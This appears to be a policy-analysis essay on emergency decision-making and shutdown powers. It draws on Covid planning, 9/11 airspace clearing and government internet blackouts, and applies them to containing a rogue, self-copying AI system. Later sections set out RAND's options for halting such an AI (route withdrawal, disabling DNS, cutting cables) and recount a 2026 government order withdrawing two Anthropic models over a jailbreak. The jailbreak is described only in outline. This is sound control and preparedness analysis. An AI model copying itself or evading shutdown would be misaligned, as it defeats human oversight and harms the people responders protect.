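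The lockdown came 52 days after the first confirmed cases. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* calls February "a lost month" and says that poor planning had left the test and trace system inadequate, which made a lockdown more likely. RTHK's *UK Covid inquiry says lockdown delay cost 23,000 lives* (2025) reports modelling that suggested a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. The exact number needs the same caution as the German simulations described earlier. The Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports* page records that the head of Britain's statistics regulator wrote to the Inquiry in February 2026 about how the report had presented its modelling.

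Matt Hancock, who was Britain's Health Secretary at the time, told the Inquiry that assuming nobody could stop a pandemic was a much bigger error than preparing for the wrong virus. He had an interest in blaming a strategy he inherited, but he was right that the problem went beyond the choice of virus. A severe influenza pandemic would have killed hundreds of thousands of people under the same plan, even if everybody had carried it out perfectly. Britain's case doesn't quite match either of Mendonça and Wallace's two situations, because officials could have followed the plan but ministers abandoned it over the deaths it accepted.

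What they improvised in its place came quickly where the legal power or the money already existed, and slowly where somebody first had to build something. A stay-at-home order took days once ministers had decided on one, because a law already gave them the power. The Treasury had no economic plan for a pandemic, but it could borrow. George Osborne, a former Chancellor, told the Inquiry that there was "no point having a contingency plan you can't pay for". Building up laboratories and trained contact tracers took months.

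Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat until August 2020, argued in defence that nobody can plan for everything and that her staff did not have the capacity to work through several pandemic scenarios. Hallett accepts that surprises happen but disputes that the Covid-19 pandemic was one, since SARS and MERS had already shown what coronaviruses could do. Hindsight makes that judgement easier, although Exercise Alice had produced its 12 actions four years before the pandemic.

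### Clearing the sky on 11 September 2001

Before 9/11, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, had a plan for hijackings. Controllers would report a hijacking up the line to FAA headquarters, which would ask the Pentagon for fighter aircraft. Planners expected hijackers to make demands and leave time for those calls. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sept. 11, Minute by Minute*, they did not expect hijackers to switch off the transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft on radar. The 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17* notes that controllers, managers and the armed forces had last dealt with a hijacking together in 1993. The Commission's final report described the procedure as "unsuited in every respect" to what happened on 9/11.

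| Eastern time | Step | Planned, delegated or invented |
|---|---|---|
| 8:38 | Boston controllers phone an air defence unit directly about the first hijacked aircraft | Invented: the plan required them to go through headquarters |
| 9:03 | A second aircraft hits the World Trade Center | |
| 9:25 | The FAA's Command Center stops all take-offs nationwide while executives at headquarters are still discussing it | Delegated |
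| 9:36 | Controllers in Cleveland ask whether anyone has requested fighters for United 93, and the Command Center replies that people higher up must decide | Planned |
| 9:42 | The Command Center learns from television that an aircraft has hit the Pentagon, and soon orders every aircraft to land | Delegated authority, put to a new use |
| 10:03 | United 93 crashes after its passengers fight back | |
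| 12:16 | The sky over the United States is clear of civil aircraft | Routine work on an unprecedented scale |

On September 11, 2001, Ben Sliney ordered all aircraft over the United States to land. It was his first day as national operations manager at the FAA's Command Center. About 4,500 aircraft came down without an accident. Nobody had written a plan for this event, and *The 9/11 Commission Report* calls the order "unprecedented". The armed forces had a Cold War plan for clearing the airspace before a Soviet attack, but they put a modified version into effect only after Sliney had acted. Controllers and pilots already knew how to divert an aircraft to another airport, so Sliney had to improvise little beyond the decision itself.

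On the morning of 11 September 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration faced several decisions with much the same information, which makes for an unusually good comparison. Its Command Center could stop take-offs and land aircraft on its own authority. It stopped take-offs 22 minutes after the second crash and ordered aircraft to land within minutes of learning about the Pentagon. Requesting fighters was up to headquarters, which had still not done so when United 93 crashed, 27 minutes after Cleveland's controllers asked whether anyone had. The air defence unit first heard of the hijacking at 10:07, after the crash. This is evidence for delegation, though the decisions were not equally hard. A needless landing order costs money and strands passengers, while sending fighters after an airliner might end in a shootdown.

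Boston's shortcut also saved time, giving the air defence unit nine minutes' notice before the first crash. This was the longest warning it had for any of the four aircraft, but it was still too short for fighters to arrive.

Delegation helped less with detection. At 9:01, New York told the Command Center that events were "escalating big, big time", according to the FAA transcript quoted by Suzanne McGee. But another hijacked aircraft, American 77, flew unnoticed towards Washington for 36 minutes, according to the hearing transcript published by CNN (2004). Neither the Command Center nor headquarters had asked neighbouring control centres to search for it on radar.

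Sliney's order may not have prevented any harm. United 93 was the only hijacked aircraft still flying at 9:42, its hijackers ignored instructions, and investigators did not establish that another hijacking was about to happen. The case is good evidence that standing authority can produce a fast decision in an unforeseen event, but it doesn't show how much harm the decision prevented.

### Rebuilding New York's emergency centre

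New York City had built an emergency operations centre on the 23rd floor of 7 World Trade Center, next to the twin towers. Officials from dozens of agencies were supposed to gather there in a crisis. Staff evacuated it at about 9:30 on the morning of the 11 September 2001 attacks, and the city had no backup site. The building collapsed at 5:20 that afternoon.

Staff worked from temporary quarters, including the police academy, and within three days had opened a new centre on Pier 92, beside the Hudson River. Mayor Rudolph Giuliani told the 9/11 Commission that it was at least two and a half times the size of the old one. The pier was available because the city had arranged to hold a drill there on 12 September to practise handing out medicine after a biological attack.

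The city had planned the division of work between agencies and a drill for a different emergency. City officials already had the authority to take over space and call in equipment, and federal and state agencies brought more. Staff improvised the location and layout. Kendra and Wachtendorf (2003) concluded that the organisation had survived the loss of its building. People knew their roles and one another, so they could resume work wherever there was room. The Center for Technology in Government's *Information, Technology, and Coordination*, based on 29 interviews, likewise describes unfamiliar problems and ingenious solutions.

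People who emphasise improvisation often cite this case, but it has limits as evidence. New York is rich, help came from across the country, and having the pier available was partly luck. Three days was also far too long for the most urgent decisions. Both towers had fallen by 10:28, and police and fire commanders had to manage that first hour and three-quarters without a working joint centre. A backup site could have been open the same morning. In the earlier example of AI copies that double every two days, the number of copies would nearly triple in three days.

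The drill's scenario also turned out to be useful. Richard Rotanz, a city official, helped to re-establish the centre. The introduction to a talk by Rotanz (2002) credits his earlier planning for bioterrorism, including a process for distributing medicine, with enabling the city to handle the anthrax letters that autumn. This is hardly an independent assessment, but it suggests that detailed plans are sometimes used for the kind of event they describe.

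### Preparing functions

All of this points to a middle position, in which planners prepare the functions that any response needs, such as command, contacts, money and legal power, instead of writing one plan for each scenario. The best-known example is the incident command system. Nash's *The Incident Command System* traces it to the California wildfires of the 1970s, when crews from many fire services had to work together. The system uses the same roles, such as an incident commander and heads of operations, planning, logistics and finance, for a fire, a flood or an oil spill. The first officer to arrive takes command and fills the other roles only as the event grows.

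Bigley and Roberts (2001), in *The Incident Command System*, studied how one fire department used the system and found that its hierarchy can adapt to unexpected events in several ways.

- **Structure.** Commanders add and remove parts of the organisation as the fire changes, and people switch roles or drop them when a role is no longer needed.
- **Authority.** Formal rank stays the same, but the power to decide a particular question can move to whoever knows most about it.
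- **Improvisation.** Crews may depart from routines or use tools in unusual ways, as long as they serve the commander's aims and don't endanger others.
- **Shared information.** Officers at each level keep an up-to-date picture of the fire and brief whoever relieves them, so that one crew's improvisation does not surprise another.

Improvising therefore depends on preparation. A firefighter can safely break a routine because everyone else knows the routine and can tell what has changed. But Bigley and Roberts studied a single department that fights fires every week, and they did not measure whether the system made its response faster. Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006), who examined American search and rescue teams, found that incident command works best among people who already belong to one professional community and face familiar tasks. A developer, a cloud company and an internet provider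 meeting during an AI incident would have neither a shared professional community nor familiar tasks.

The system can also fail among experienced crews. In June 2013 a wildfire at Yarnell Hill in Arizona killed 19 firefighters while an incident command organisation was in place. The official investigation found a gap of more than 30 minutes in the information about the firefighters' movements. *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill* argues that the usual models of reliable organisations neglect pitfalls that can make the whole system collapse in chaotic conditions.

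British officials moved towards preparing functions after the pandemic. Christopher Wormald, then the health department's most senior official, told the Inquiry that "we were overreliant on plans, period", and that his department now thought in terms of flexible capabilities. Hallett agrees that a strategy must be adaptable, but she wants the government to keep using scenarios. She recommends that the government consider many scenarios for each type of emergency, set out the possible responses and their side effects, and reassess the strategy at least every three years.

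The eight hospital beds show why she is right to keep the scenarios. In January 2020 Britain already had the functions it needed, including testing, contact tracing and isolation, but they were far too small because officials had sized them for a handful of patients. Planners can only decide how large a general capability should be by imagining particular events, including some much worse than the last.

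CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, can issue emergency directives whatever the kind of flaw, so it could use them for SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange and Log4Shell without a new law or a plan for any of them.

For AI, the clearest mismatch is between a plan for a model that its developer hosts and a crisis in which somebody has copied the weights. Under a playbook for the hosted model, the developer stops the run and cancels the access keys, but neither step works against copies on other people's machines. The shutdown order in the AI Kill Switch Act has the same limit. Under the American practices of October 2026, each developer defines its own scenarios, so a developer that leaves out copied weights will have no planned response to them. Contacts at several cloud companies and a duty officer with the authority to call them would be useful whether the model is hosted or copied. Scenarios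 would then help planners decide how much capacity they need. A cloud company that can close 50 accounts a night has the right capability, but it would need more than two months to close the 3,200 in the earlier example, even if the copies stopped multiplying.

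## Government power to shut down communications networks, and how it has been used

Contacts and duty officers for an AI emergency are mostly still proposals, but many governments have long had the power to shut down telephone and internet networks. They use it hundreds of times a year, so there is a record of how such a power works in practice. Operators can cut service within minutes of receiving an order. Officials also use the power during protests, elections and school exams, and sometimes keep shutdowns in force for months.

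### Minutes to act, days to decide

Just after midnight on 28 January 2011, during the protests against President Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's largest internet providers disconnected from the rest of the world. Renesys, a firm that monitored internet traffic, saw them withdraw their routes (the announcements that tell other networks how to reach them) one after another over about 13 minutes. James Cowie of Renesys thought the sequence looked like people receiving phone calls one at a time. A smaller provider, Noor, stayed online for about three more days.

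NetBlocks, a monitoring group, estimated that Iranian authorities needed about 24 hours in November 2019 to reduce internet traffic to roughly 5% of normal. On 8 January 2026, traffic fell by about 90% within half an hour, according to Cloudflare. Iran had brought its networks under closer central control between the two shutdowns, which probably explains much of why the second was faster, though practice may have helped too.

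| Blackout | From the first large protests to the start of the blackout | From the first drop in traffic to near-total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt, January 2011 | 2 to 3 days | About 13 minutes for the main providers |
| Iran, November 2019 | About a day | About 24 hours |
| Iran, January 2026 | 11 days | About 90% lost in half an hour |

The last column covers only part of the action step, because nobody outside these governments knows when the orders went out. The middle column overstates the length of the decision step, since a government may wait deliberately. Even so, deciding probably took longer than acting in Egypt and in Iran in 2026. The legal power to act immediately does not ensure that a government's leaders will decide quickly.

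Egypt's operators could act quickly because there were few of them, they held government licences and their staff lived in the country. Vodafone said at the time that Egyptian law obliged it to comply. A foreign cloud company hosting copies of an AI system would have less reason to obey and might not know whether the order was genuine.

India has solved part of the second problem. Its rules require telecom operators to name officers to receive shutdown orders, which a police officer of at least superintendent rank delivers. This standing contact between government and industry is used dozens of times a year. Nobody seems to have published how long operators take to carry out the orders, although the government could easily collect the figures.

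### Who decides, and who reviews the decision

| Power | Who decides | Test | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| US section 706, radio and mobile networks | President | Proclaimed war, threat of war, public peril, disaster or other national emergency | Nobody named in the law |
| US section 706, wired networks | President | Proclaimed state or threat of war | Congress may set an end date |
| US wireless procedure (SOP 303) | State homeland security advisers or the Department of Homeland Security | A set of questions | A federal coordination centre, before the shutdown |
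| India's suspension rules | A senior home affairs official, national or state | Public emergency or public safety | A committee of officials; courts if somebody sues |
| Britain's Communications Act 2003 | A minister, acting through the regulator Ofcom | Necessary for public safety, public health or national security | Courts if somebody sues |
| Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Ministers, by emergency regulations | Urgent need to deal with a threat of serious damage | Parliament within days; courts |
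| Egypt's telecommunications law of 2003 | Security authorities | Disaster, mobilisation or national security | Administrative courts, afterwards |
| Iran's practice | The country's top security council | The council's own view of national security | No independent body |

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the broadest American power over communications networks, but it did not cover wired networks at first. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, President Franklin Roosevelt issued an order on the use and control of radio stations on 10 December 1941, three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Congress did not add the power over wired networks until 26 January 1942, so the government had to wait 50 days after the attack for that authority.

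In an AI emergency, a self-copying AI system could plausibly count as a public peril, which would let the President close mobile networks. But data centres mostly depend on cables, which the President can close only during a state or threat of war. Lawyers would have to argue that software with no country behind it can threaten war. Blaming a foreign government would be easier, so the law gives hurried officials a reason to prefer the wrong attribution. RAND's cabinet games suggest that this mistake could be very damaging.

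Other parts of the law are also dated. The largest fine for a company that disobeys is $5,000, unless it intends to harm the United States or help a foreign nation. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would allow fines of up to $20 million a day. The President has delegated the powers to the director of the White House science office, but the director can use them only after the President issues the necessary proclamation. Congress can end a wire shutdown by passing a resolution without the President's signature. The Supreme Court rejected that kind of veto in 1983, so this check may not survive a legal challenge.

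Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet* quotes Jessica Rosenworcel, then a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), as saying that nobody had directly applied section 706 to the internet. The article therefore provides no evidence about how quickly the government could use that power on the internet.

### The American bill that would have narrowed the power

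In February 2010 a Washington think tank simulated a cyberattack in an exercise called Cyber ShockWave. Jamie Gorelick, a former deputy attorney general who played the Attorney General, said repeatedly that the law did not settle what the President could order companies to do. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2010) took up her point. It read section 706 as allowing the President to shut down a whole network, but doubted that the law allowed narrower orders, such as blocking one malicious pattern of traffic or telling a power company to protect its computers.

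The committee's bill, the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act, was meant to fill that gap. It would have let the President order emergency measures if someone was exploiting, or was about to exploit, a weakness in critical infrastructure. The bill required the measures to be the least disruptive that would work and barred the President from taking over the infrastructure. The measures would have expired after 30 days unless the President extended them, and Congress would have had to approve any extension beyond 120 days.

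The press called the bill an internet kill switch. According to ProPublica, it reached the Senate's calendar but never became law. eWeek's *U.S. Senators Say Cyber-Security Bill Different From Egypt's Web 'Kill Switch'* reported that after Egypt's blackout, the bill's sponsors had to explain how their plan differed from Mubarak's. A later version that prohibited shutting down the internet also failed.

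Congress rejected the more precise power and left the older, broader one in place. In 2026, a President dealing with an AI system might still find it legally easier to shut down a network than to order a cloud company to close 50 accounts.

### The secret procedure and the BART stations

After the London bombings of July 2005, American authorities cut mobile service in New York's road tunnels without warning the carriers. An advisory committee then asked for a single process, and in 2006 officials approved Standard Operating Procedure 303, a voluntary arrangement for shutting down and restoring mobile networks in an emergency, such as the threat of a bomb triggered by phone.

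Under the shutdown procedure described in the D.C. Circuit's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2015), a state's homeland security adviser or the Department of Homeland Security decides to cut service. A federal coordination centre checks that the request is genuine, asks the requester a fixed series of questions about whether the shutdown is necessary, and notifies the carriers. A similar process restores service. The authentication and the questions should each take minutes if the centre is staffed, and both would be useful in a hotline for taking down AI systems.

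The public has never seen the full questions. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, requested the document in July 2012, and the department first said it could find no such record. A judge ordered its release in 2013, but the appeals court reversed the ruling, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2016. The department argued that criminals could use the verification methods to impersonate officials and switch networks back on. This risk is a good reason to withhold the passwords, but a weaker reason to withhold the test officials must apply.

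As far as outsiders can tell, the best-known American shutdown did not go through this process. On 11 August 2011 the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) cut mobile service in four San Francisco stations to prevent a protest over a police shooting. An earlier protest had disrupted trains but injured nobody. BART said it had credible information about a danger to passengers. According to Mother Jones (2011), service was off from 4 to 7 pm, and BART had reportedly cut power to the underground equipment. An AT&T representative said the carriers were not involved.

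BART could move quickly because nobody else had to agree. For three hours, passengers on the platforms couldn't make emergency calls by mobile phone. In an *Emergency Petition for Declaratory Ruling*, campaigners asked the FCC to declare that local police may not suspend service without an order from a regulator or a court. The FCC promised a public process, according to Phone Scoop (2011), but does not appear to have issued any rules.

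Four days after the shutdown, BART left cell service on during another protest that closed four stations (Elias 2011, *SF protests go on without new wireless shutdowns*). In 2013 California passed a law requiring a court order before a government body interrupts communications. In an extreme emergency the body may act first, but it must then apply to a court within six hours.

### Britain and India

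The British powers are almost untested on whole networks, but the police used a related power on the day of the London bombings. Mobile networks could then restrict service to phones registered in advance for emergency workers. The senior commanders decided against this, partly because they weren't sure that the right people had such phones. The City of London Police could also request the restriction. A London Assembly review found in 2006 that they asked the operator O2 to impose it around Aldgate station anyway, and that it lasted nearly five hours.

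In India, the power to order a shutdown normally belongs to the top home affairs official in the national or state government. If that official can't act, a more junior authorised official may issue the order, but it lapses unless the senior official confirms it within 24 hours. A committee then reviews the order. Its members work for the government that issued it, and none of them is a judge.

India's Supreme Court examined the rules on shutdowns after the government cut communications in Kashmir in August 2019, when it revoked the region's special status. The journalist Anuradha Bhasin challenged the blackout because her newspaper could not operate normally. In January 2020 the Court ruled in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* that the government may not suspend the internet indefinitely, that shutdowns must be proportionate and regularly reviewed, and that officials must publish their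 orders so that people can challenge them.

After five months, the Court told the government to review its own orders but did not order anyone to reconnect Kashmir. Slow mobile internet returned later that month, at first with access only to approved websites. Fast service did not return until February 2021, 18 months after the cut.

### What governments use the power for

Rosson and Anthonio (2026), in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, count at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. In 2025, Myanmar had 95, India 65, Pakistan 20, Russia 19 and Iran 11. They wrote the report for Access Now, a digital rights group that campaigns against shutdowns. Their count includes orders to operators, blocks on single platforms, jamming and attacks on infrastructure. It probably misses some small shutdowns and may rise as monitoring improves.

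Conflict was the most common setting for shutdowns, with 125 in 14 countries. Protests accounted for 64 in 19 countries, and others accompanied elections or exams. Russian authorities cited drone threats as a reason for shutdowns. Tanzania was offline for five days around its October 2025 election.

Governments' reasons for shutdowns are often hard to check because many governments don't give any. Authorities publicly acknowledged only a third of the protest-related shutdowns. Rosson and Anthonio also found 70 shutdowns that coincided with grave human rights abuses. This doesn't establish that the shutdowns caused the abuses, but shutdowns make abuses harder to report.

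Many shutdowns outlast any emergency. At the end of 2025, 75 shutdowns were still in force in 33 countries. Iran's blackout of January 2026 had lasted more than 90 hours when TechRadar's *Internet censorship hit 'half the world’s population' in 2025, Surfshark warns* (2026) was published. Millions of Iranians were offline in March, by which time the country was at war with the United States and Israel.

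### Effects on violence, and the cost

Governments usually say that a shutdown will prevent violence by stopping rumours and making it harder for crowds to organise. Jan Rydzak (2019) tested this in *Of Blackouts and Bandhs*, using daily data on protests and shutdowns in Indian states in 2016. Violence grew more from one day of protest to the next under a blackout than it typically did when people stayed connected. The effect on peaceful protest was ambiguous. Rydzak argues that blackouts push people from peaceful marches to riots because marches need more coordination.

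The main objection to the study is that officials cut the network where they expect trouble, so the violence might have grown anyway. Comparing successive days of protest partly addresses this, but it can't show what officials knew when they ordered the shutdown. The study is stronger evidence that shutdowns don't reliably calm protests than that they always inflame them.

Research elsewhere also gives little support to the official argument. Anita Gohdes (2015) found in *Pulling the Plug* that Syrian government forces killed more people during network outages, which suggests that the outages accompanied offensives. Navid Hassanpour (2014) argued that Egypt's blackout spread the protests across more of Cairo, because people went out to learn what was happening. Mubarak resigned two weeks after the cut. These studies concern crowds and armies, so they are not direct evidence about software.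 But Rydzak's explanation applies more widely, since a blackout does most harm to whichever side needs the network more.

The OECD estimated that Egypt's five-day blackout cost at least $90 million. A 2016 Deloitte report for Facebook estimated that a highly connected country would lose $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people. At that rate the United States would lose about $800 million a day, and probably much more now that its economy has grown and relies more on online services. Facebook had an interest in a high figure, but both estimates leave out the harm to people who could not call an ambulance.

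### Which safeguards worked

Prompt review by a national court has the best record of ending shutdowns. In January 2019 Zimbabwe's High Court ruled that the minister who ordered a shutdown had no legal power to do so, and service returned within about a week of the first cut. In December 2019, eight days after officials cut off mobile internet in the Indian state of Assam, the high court there ordered it restored, and service returned the next morning. The governments might have ended the shutdowns soon anyway, because the protests in both places were fading.

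Courts that ruled late had much less effect. The West African regional court ruled in 2025 that Senegal's 2023 shutdowns were unlawful, long after service had returned. In Egypt, a court fined Mubarak and two of his ministers 540 million Egyptian pounds over the 2011 blackout, but a higher court cancelled the fine in 2018.

An official who can renew a shutdown order can easily get around its automatic expiry. India limits each order to 15 days, but officials in the state of Manipur kept mobile internet off for more than 200 days in 2023 by issuing one short order after another. Expiry is a stronger check if someone else must agree to an extension. British emergency regulations lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both houses approve them. In the United States, Representative Anna Eshoo's *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act* would have cancelled an order 48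 hours after the President notified Congress unless three-fifths of each house supported it. The bill did not pass, and the British rule has not been tested in a real shutdown.

Indian officials often ignore the Supreme Court's ruling that they must publish shutdown orders. Human Rights Watch and the Internet Freedom Foundation (2023) found that 11 of the 18 states that shut down the internet between 2020 and 2022 had not published their orders. Citizens have little to challenge in court without a published order, so this failure also weakens judicial oversight. India's shutdowns fell from 84 in 2024 to 65 in 2025, but no evidence links the fall to the ruling.

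Limiting a shutdown to a small area and a short time reduces the harm from a mistake but doesn't make one less likely. BART shut down service at four stations for three hours, and O2 restricted service in one district for an afternoon, yet both cut off people who may have needed help.

The California arrangement seems the best model for an AI emergency because the review doesn't delay the shutdown. If an AI's copies double every two days, waiting one day for a judge's approval means 41% more copies to remove. A review six hours after the shutdown avoids that delay, and the judge can still end a mistaken shutdown the same day. The judge would need quick access to technical evidence, which few courts have. Officials can also limit the order to specific products instead of a whole network, as the US government did with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

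### Shutting down the internet to stop a rogue AI

Each of these shutdowns affected one country or part of one. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, the RAND review mentioned earlier, Vermeer (2025) examines whether the United States could shut down the whole internet at short notice to stop an AI system from copying itself. He considers three methods, which a government could combine.

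Egypt's providers withdrew their routes. If the networks that form the internet's backbone all did the same at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But there is no definitive list of these backbone companies, most are probably outside the United States, and their monitoring systems might automatically reverse the change. A capable AI system might also find other paths through smaller networks.

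**Disabling the domain name system.** The domain name system turns names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its top level consists of 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them American and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer thinks disabling the system may be the more feasible option. But the root servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and other computers store recent answers, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. Most people would then be unable to connect, but software that had saved the numerical addresses still could.

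**Cutting physical connections.** More than 1,000 exchange points connect networks, and more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Trying to cut every connection would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and satellites and private links between large companies would still work. Vermeer considers complete disconnection physically impossible in any useful time.

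Each method would probably work only partially, and the first two would work only if the AI system could not manage without tools built for human convenience. Egypt's 13 minutes are also a poor guide to how quickly this could be done, because Washington would need companies and governments across the world to cooperate, and some of them might suspect an attack.

Even a successful network shutdown would only contain the AI system. Vermeer points out that people would still have to remove it, and coordinate that work without the internet. Cloud engineers usually close accounts remotely, developers cancel access keys online, and CISA ran part of its Log4Shell response through Slack. A blackout would disable all of these tools while leaving copies of the system running.

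Once the network returned, any copies still running would start multiplying again, so the shutdown would be worthwhile only if responders used it to find them. To do that, they would need telephones, radios or satellite links that they had set up and tested beforehand, and staff already at the data centres.

Vermeer concludes that planning with partners before a crisis would open up better options, such as coordinated local and regional responses. He told USA Today in September 2026 that cutting off one building can be "trivially easy". Getting the company to do it is harder, since a shutdown also stops its other customers' work. Vermeer argued that using the switch may never be rational for the people who control it if they are not liable for the damage caused by not using it.

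## The June 2026 order that switched off two AI models

If Vermeer is right that companies may never find it rational to shut down their own systems, a government might have to order them to. The US government did so in June 2026, and Anthropic withdrew two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from every customer. Officials feared that people would use the models for cyberattacks, though neither model had escaped human control. The episode is still the best evidence of how quickly such an order works when the company runs the model itself, because the US government had never before forced a leading AI model off the market.

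### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards blocked most requests that might help an attacker. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak (a way round the safeguards) in Fable 5 and told Anthropic.

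*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and that they sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which relays reporting by Politico, says instead that Amazon was responding to a request for feedback. In neither account did Amazon give the warning through a channel set up for such reports.

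Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the time the order arrived. The time of the shutdown comes from a piece with the same title by Willison (2026), a programmer whose script sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute.

| Time in 2026 (Eastern) | Event | Who gives the time |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak | Unnamed sources |
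| 12 June, about noon | Officials first try to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei | A person close to Anthropic |
| 1:00 pm | A government caller gives Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models | An unnamed Anthropic source |
| 5:21 pm | The written order arrives | Anthropic |
| 9:59 pm | Fable 5 stops answering | Willison's log |
| 26 June | The government lets listed US organisations use Mythos 5 again | The government's letter |
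| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | The government's letter |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | Anthropic |

Officials issued a binding order about a day after Jassy's warning, and Anthropic took another 4 hours and 38 minutes to carry it out. Willison's script got a normal answer just before 9:58 pm and an error a minute later. The shutdown itself therefore seems to have been quick, and Anthropic probably spent most of those hours deciding how to comply.

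### The 90-minute deadline

The claim that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes comes from unnamed people on the company's side. In Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), one of them describes the 1 pm call, and Politico heard a similar account. Anthropic's statement that evening does not mention a deadline.

Officials give a different account, saying export controls were a "last resort after begging them for hours". The two accounts conflict on tone and on whether officials ever asked for cooperation, but officials could have both set a deadline and held hours of talks. Politico reported three calls between Amodei and senior officials that day, and people on Anthropic's side agree that he spoke with them. If officials set a deadline, they didn't enforce it, since it would have expired at 2:30 pm, almost three hours before the written order.

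Officials also claimed they were first told that Amodei was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic calls "absolutely false". A person close to the company said that Amodei joined the talks within about 75 minutes and that Anthropic had offered other executives in the meantime. That wait would have used up most of a 90-minute deadline. A duty officer with authority to withdraw a model could have started the talks at noon, though Anthropic disagreed with the demand and might still have refused.

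On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department when it had first raised its concerns and whether it had requested a voluntary pause. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), asked for answers by 26 June. The department does not appear to have published any.

### An export rule used as a switch

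The order needed no new law because the Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it an "is informed" letter. These letters take effect at once, without public notice or comment, and the department had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The rule the department cited covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick applied it to every foreign person in the world. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, he threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

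American law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore covered foreign customers in New York and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

Lawyers disagree about whether using a model over the internet is an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to cloud software is not an export. A bill to extend the law to remote access was still before Congress, which suggests that its supporters thought the existing law fell short. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (Harvard Law Review) adds that users never see a model's weights or source code. The government could answer that rivals can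 train a copy of a model on its replies, a danger Anthropic has often raised. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the government's authority plausible and suggests that some replies, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology.

No court had tested any of this before the models went offline. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, 11 days after the order, and the government lifted the controls a week later. An old power with a doubtful legal basis can therefore still work quickly if the company prefers to comply before challenging the order. A foreign cloud company with less to lose in the United States might go to court before complying.

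### How serious the flaw was

Lutnick's letter gave no reason, so the government's case comes from what officials told reporters and posted online. One told Politico that the National Security Agency had reviewed Amazon's findings and seen enough evidence of a serious vulnerability. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and accused Anthropic of refusing to fix it. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, agreed with the administration, according to the law firm Steptoe.

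Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence, that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws it found were minor and already known. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models could find the same flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

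The public evidence favours Anthropic on this jailbreak, though most of it comes from Anthropic. That evidence doesn't show that the officials' wider fear was unreasonable. Anthropic had called models of this class too dangerous for general release, and its tests covered what Amazon's researchers had demonstrated, not what a determined attacker might do with the same jailbreak. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress in early testing towards a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities.

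### The earlier quarrel

The administration and Anthropic had been fighting for months. The company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it, and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled the company a "supply chain risk". On 26 March a judge found signs of illegal retaliation and blocked the ban, but on 8 April an appeals court sided with the military (eWeek, *Anthropic vs Washington*, 2026). Two days after the June order, Hegseth boasted online that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out (Fortune, 2026).

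This history makes it reasonable to ask whether officials used a security power to punish a critic. They restricted one company and had no reported plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, but an official told Axios that no other model reached the level of Mythos.

There is also evidence of a real security motive. The warning came from an investor in Anthropic, and at least five other companies called officials. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency wanted emergency controls before Fable 5 was released, partly because Anthropic had given Mythos to about 50 more organisations than the government had approved. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on 26 June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 release to partners the government had approved, so officials were not worried only about Anthropic.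 But without written reasons, a court or Congress could not easily tell whether the order was based on security concerns or a grudge.

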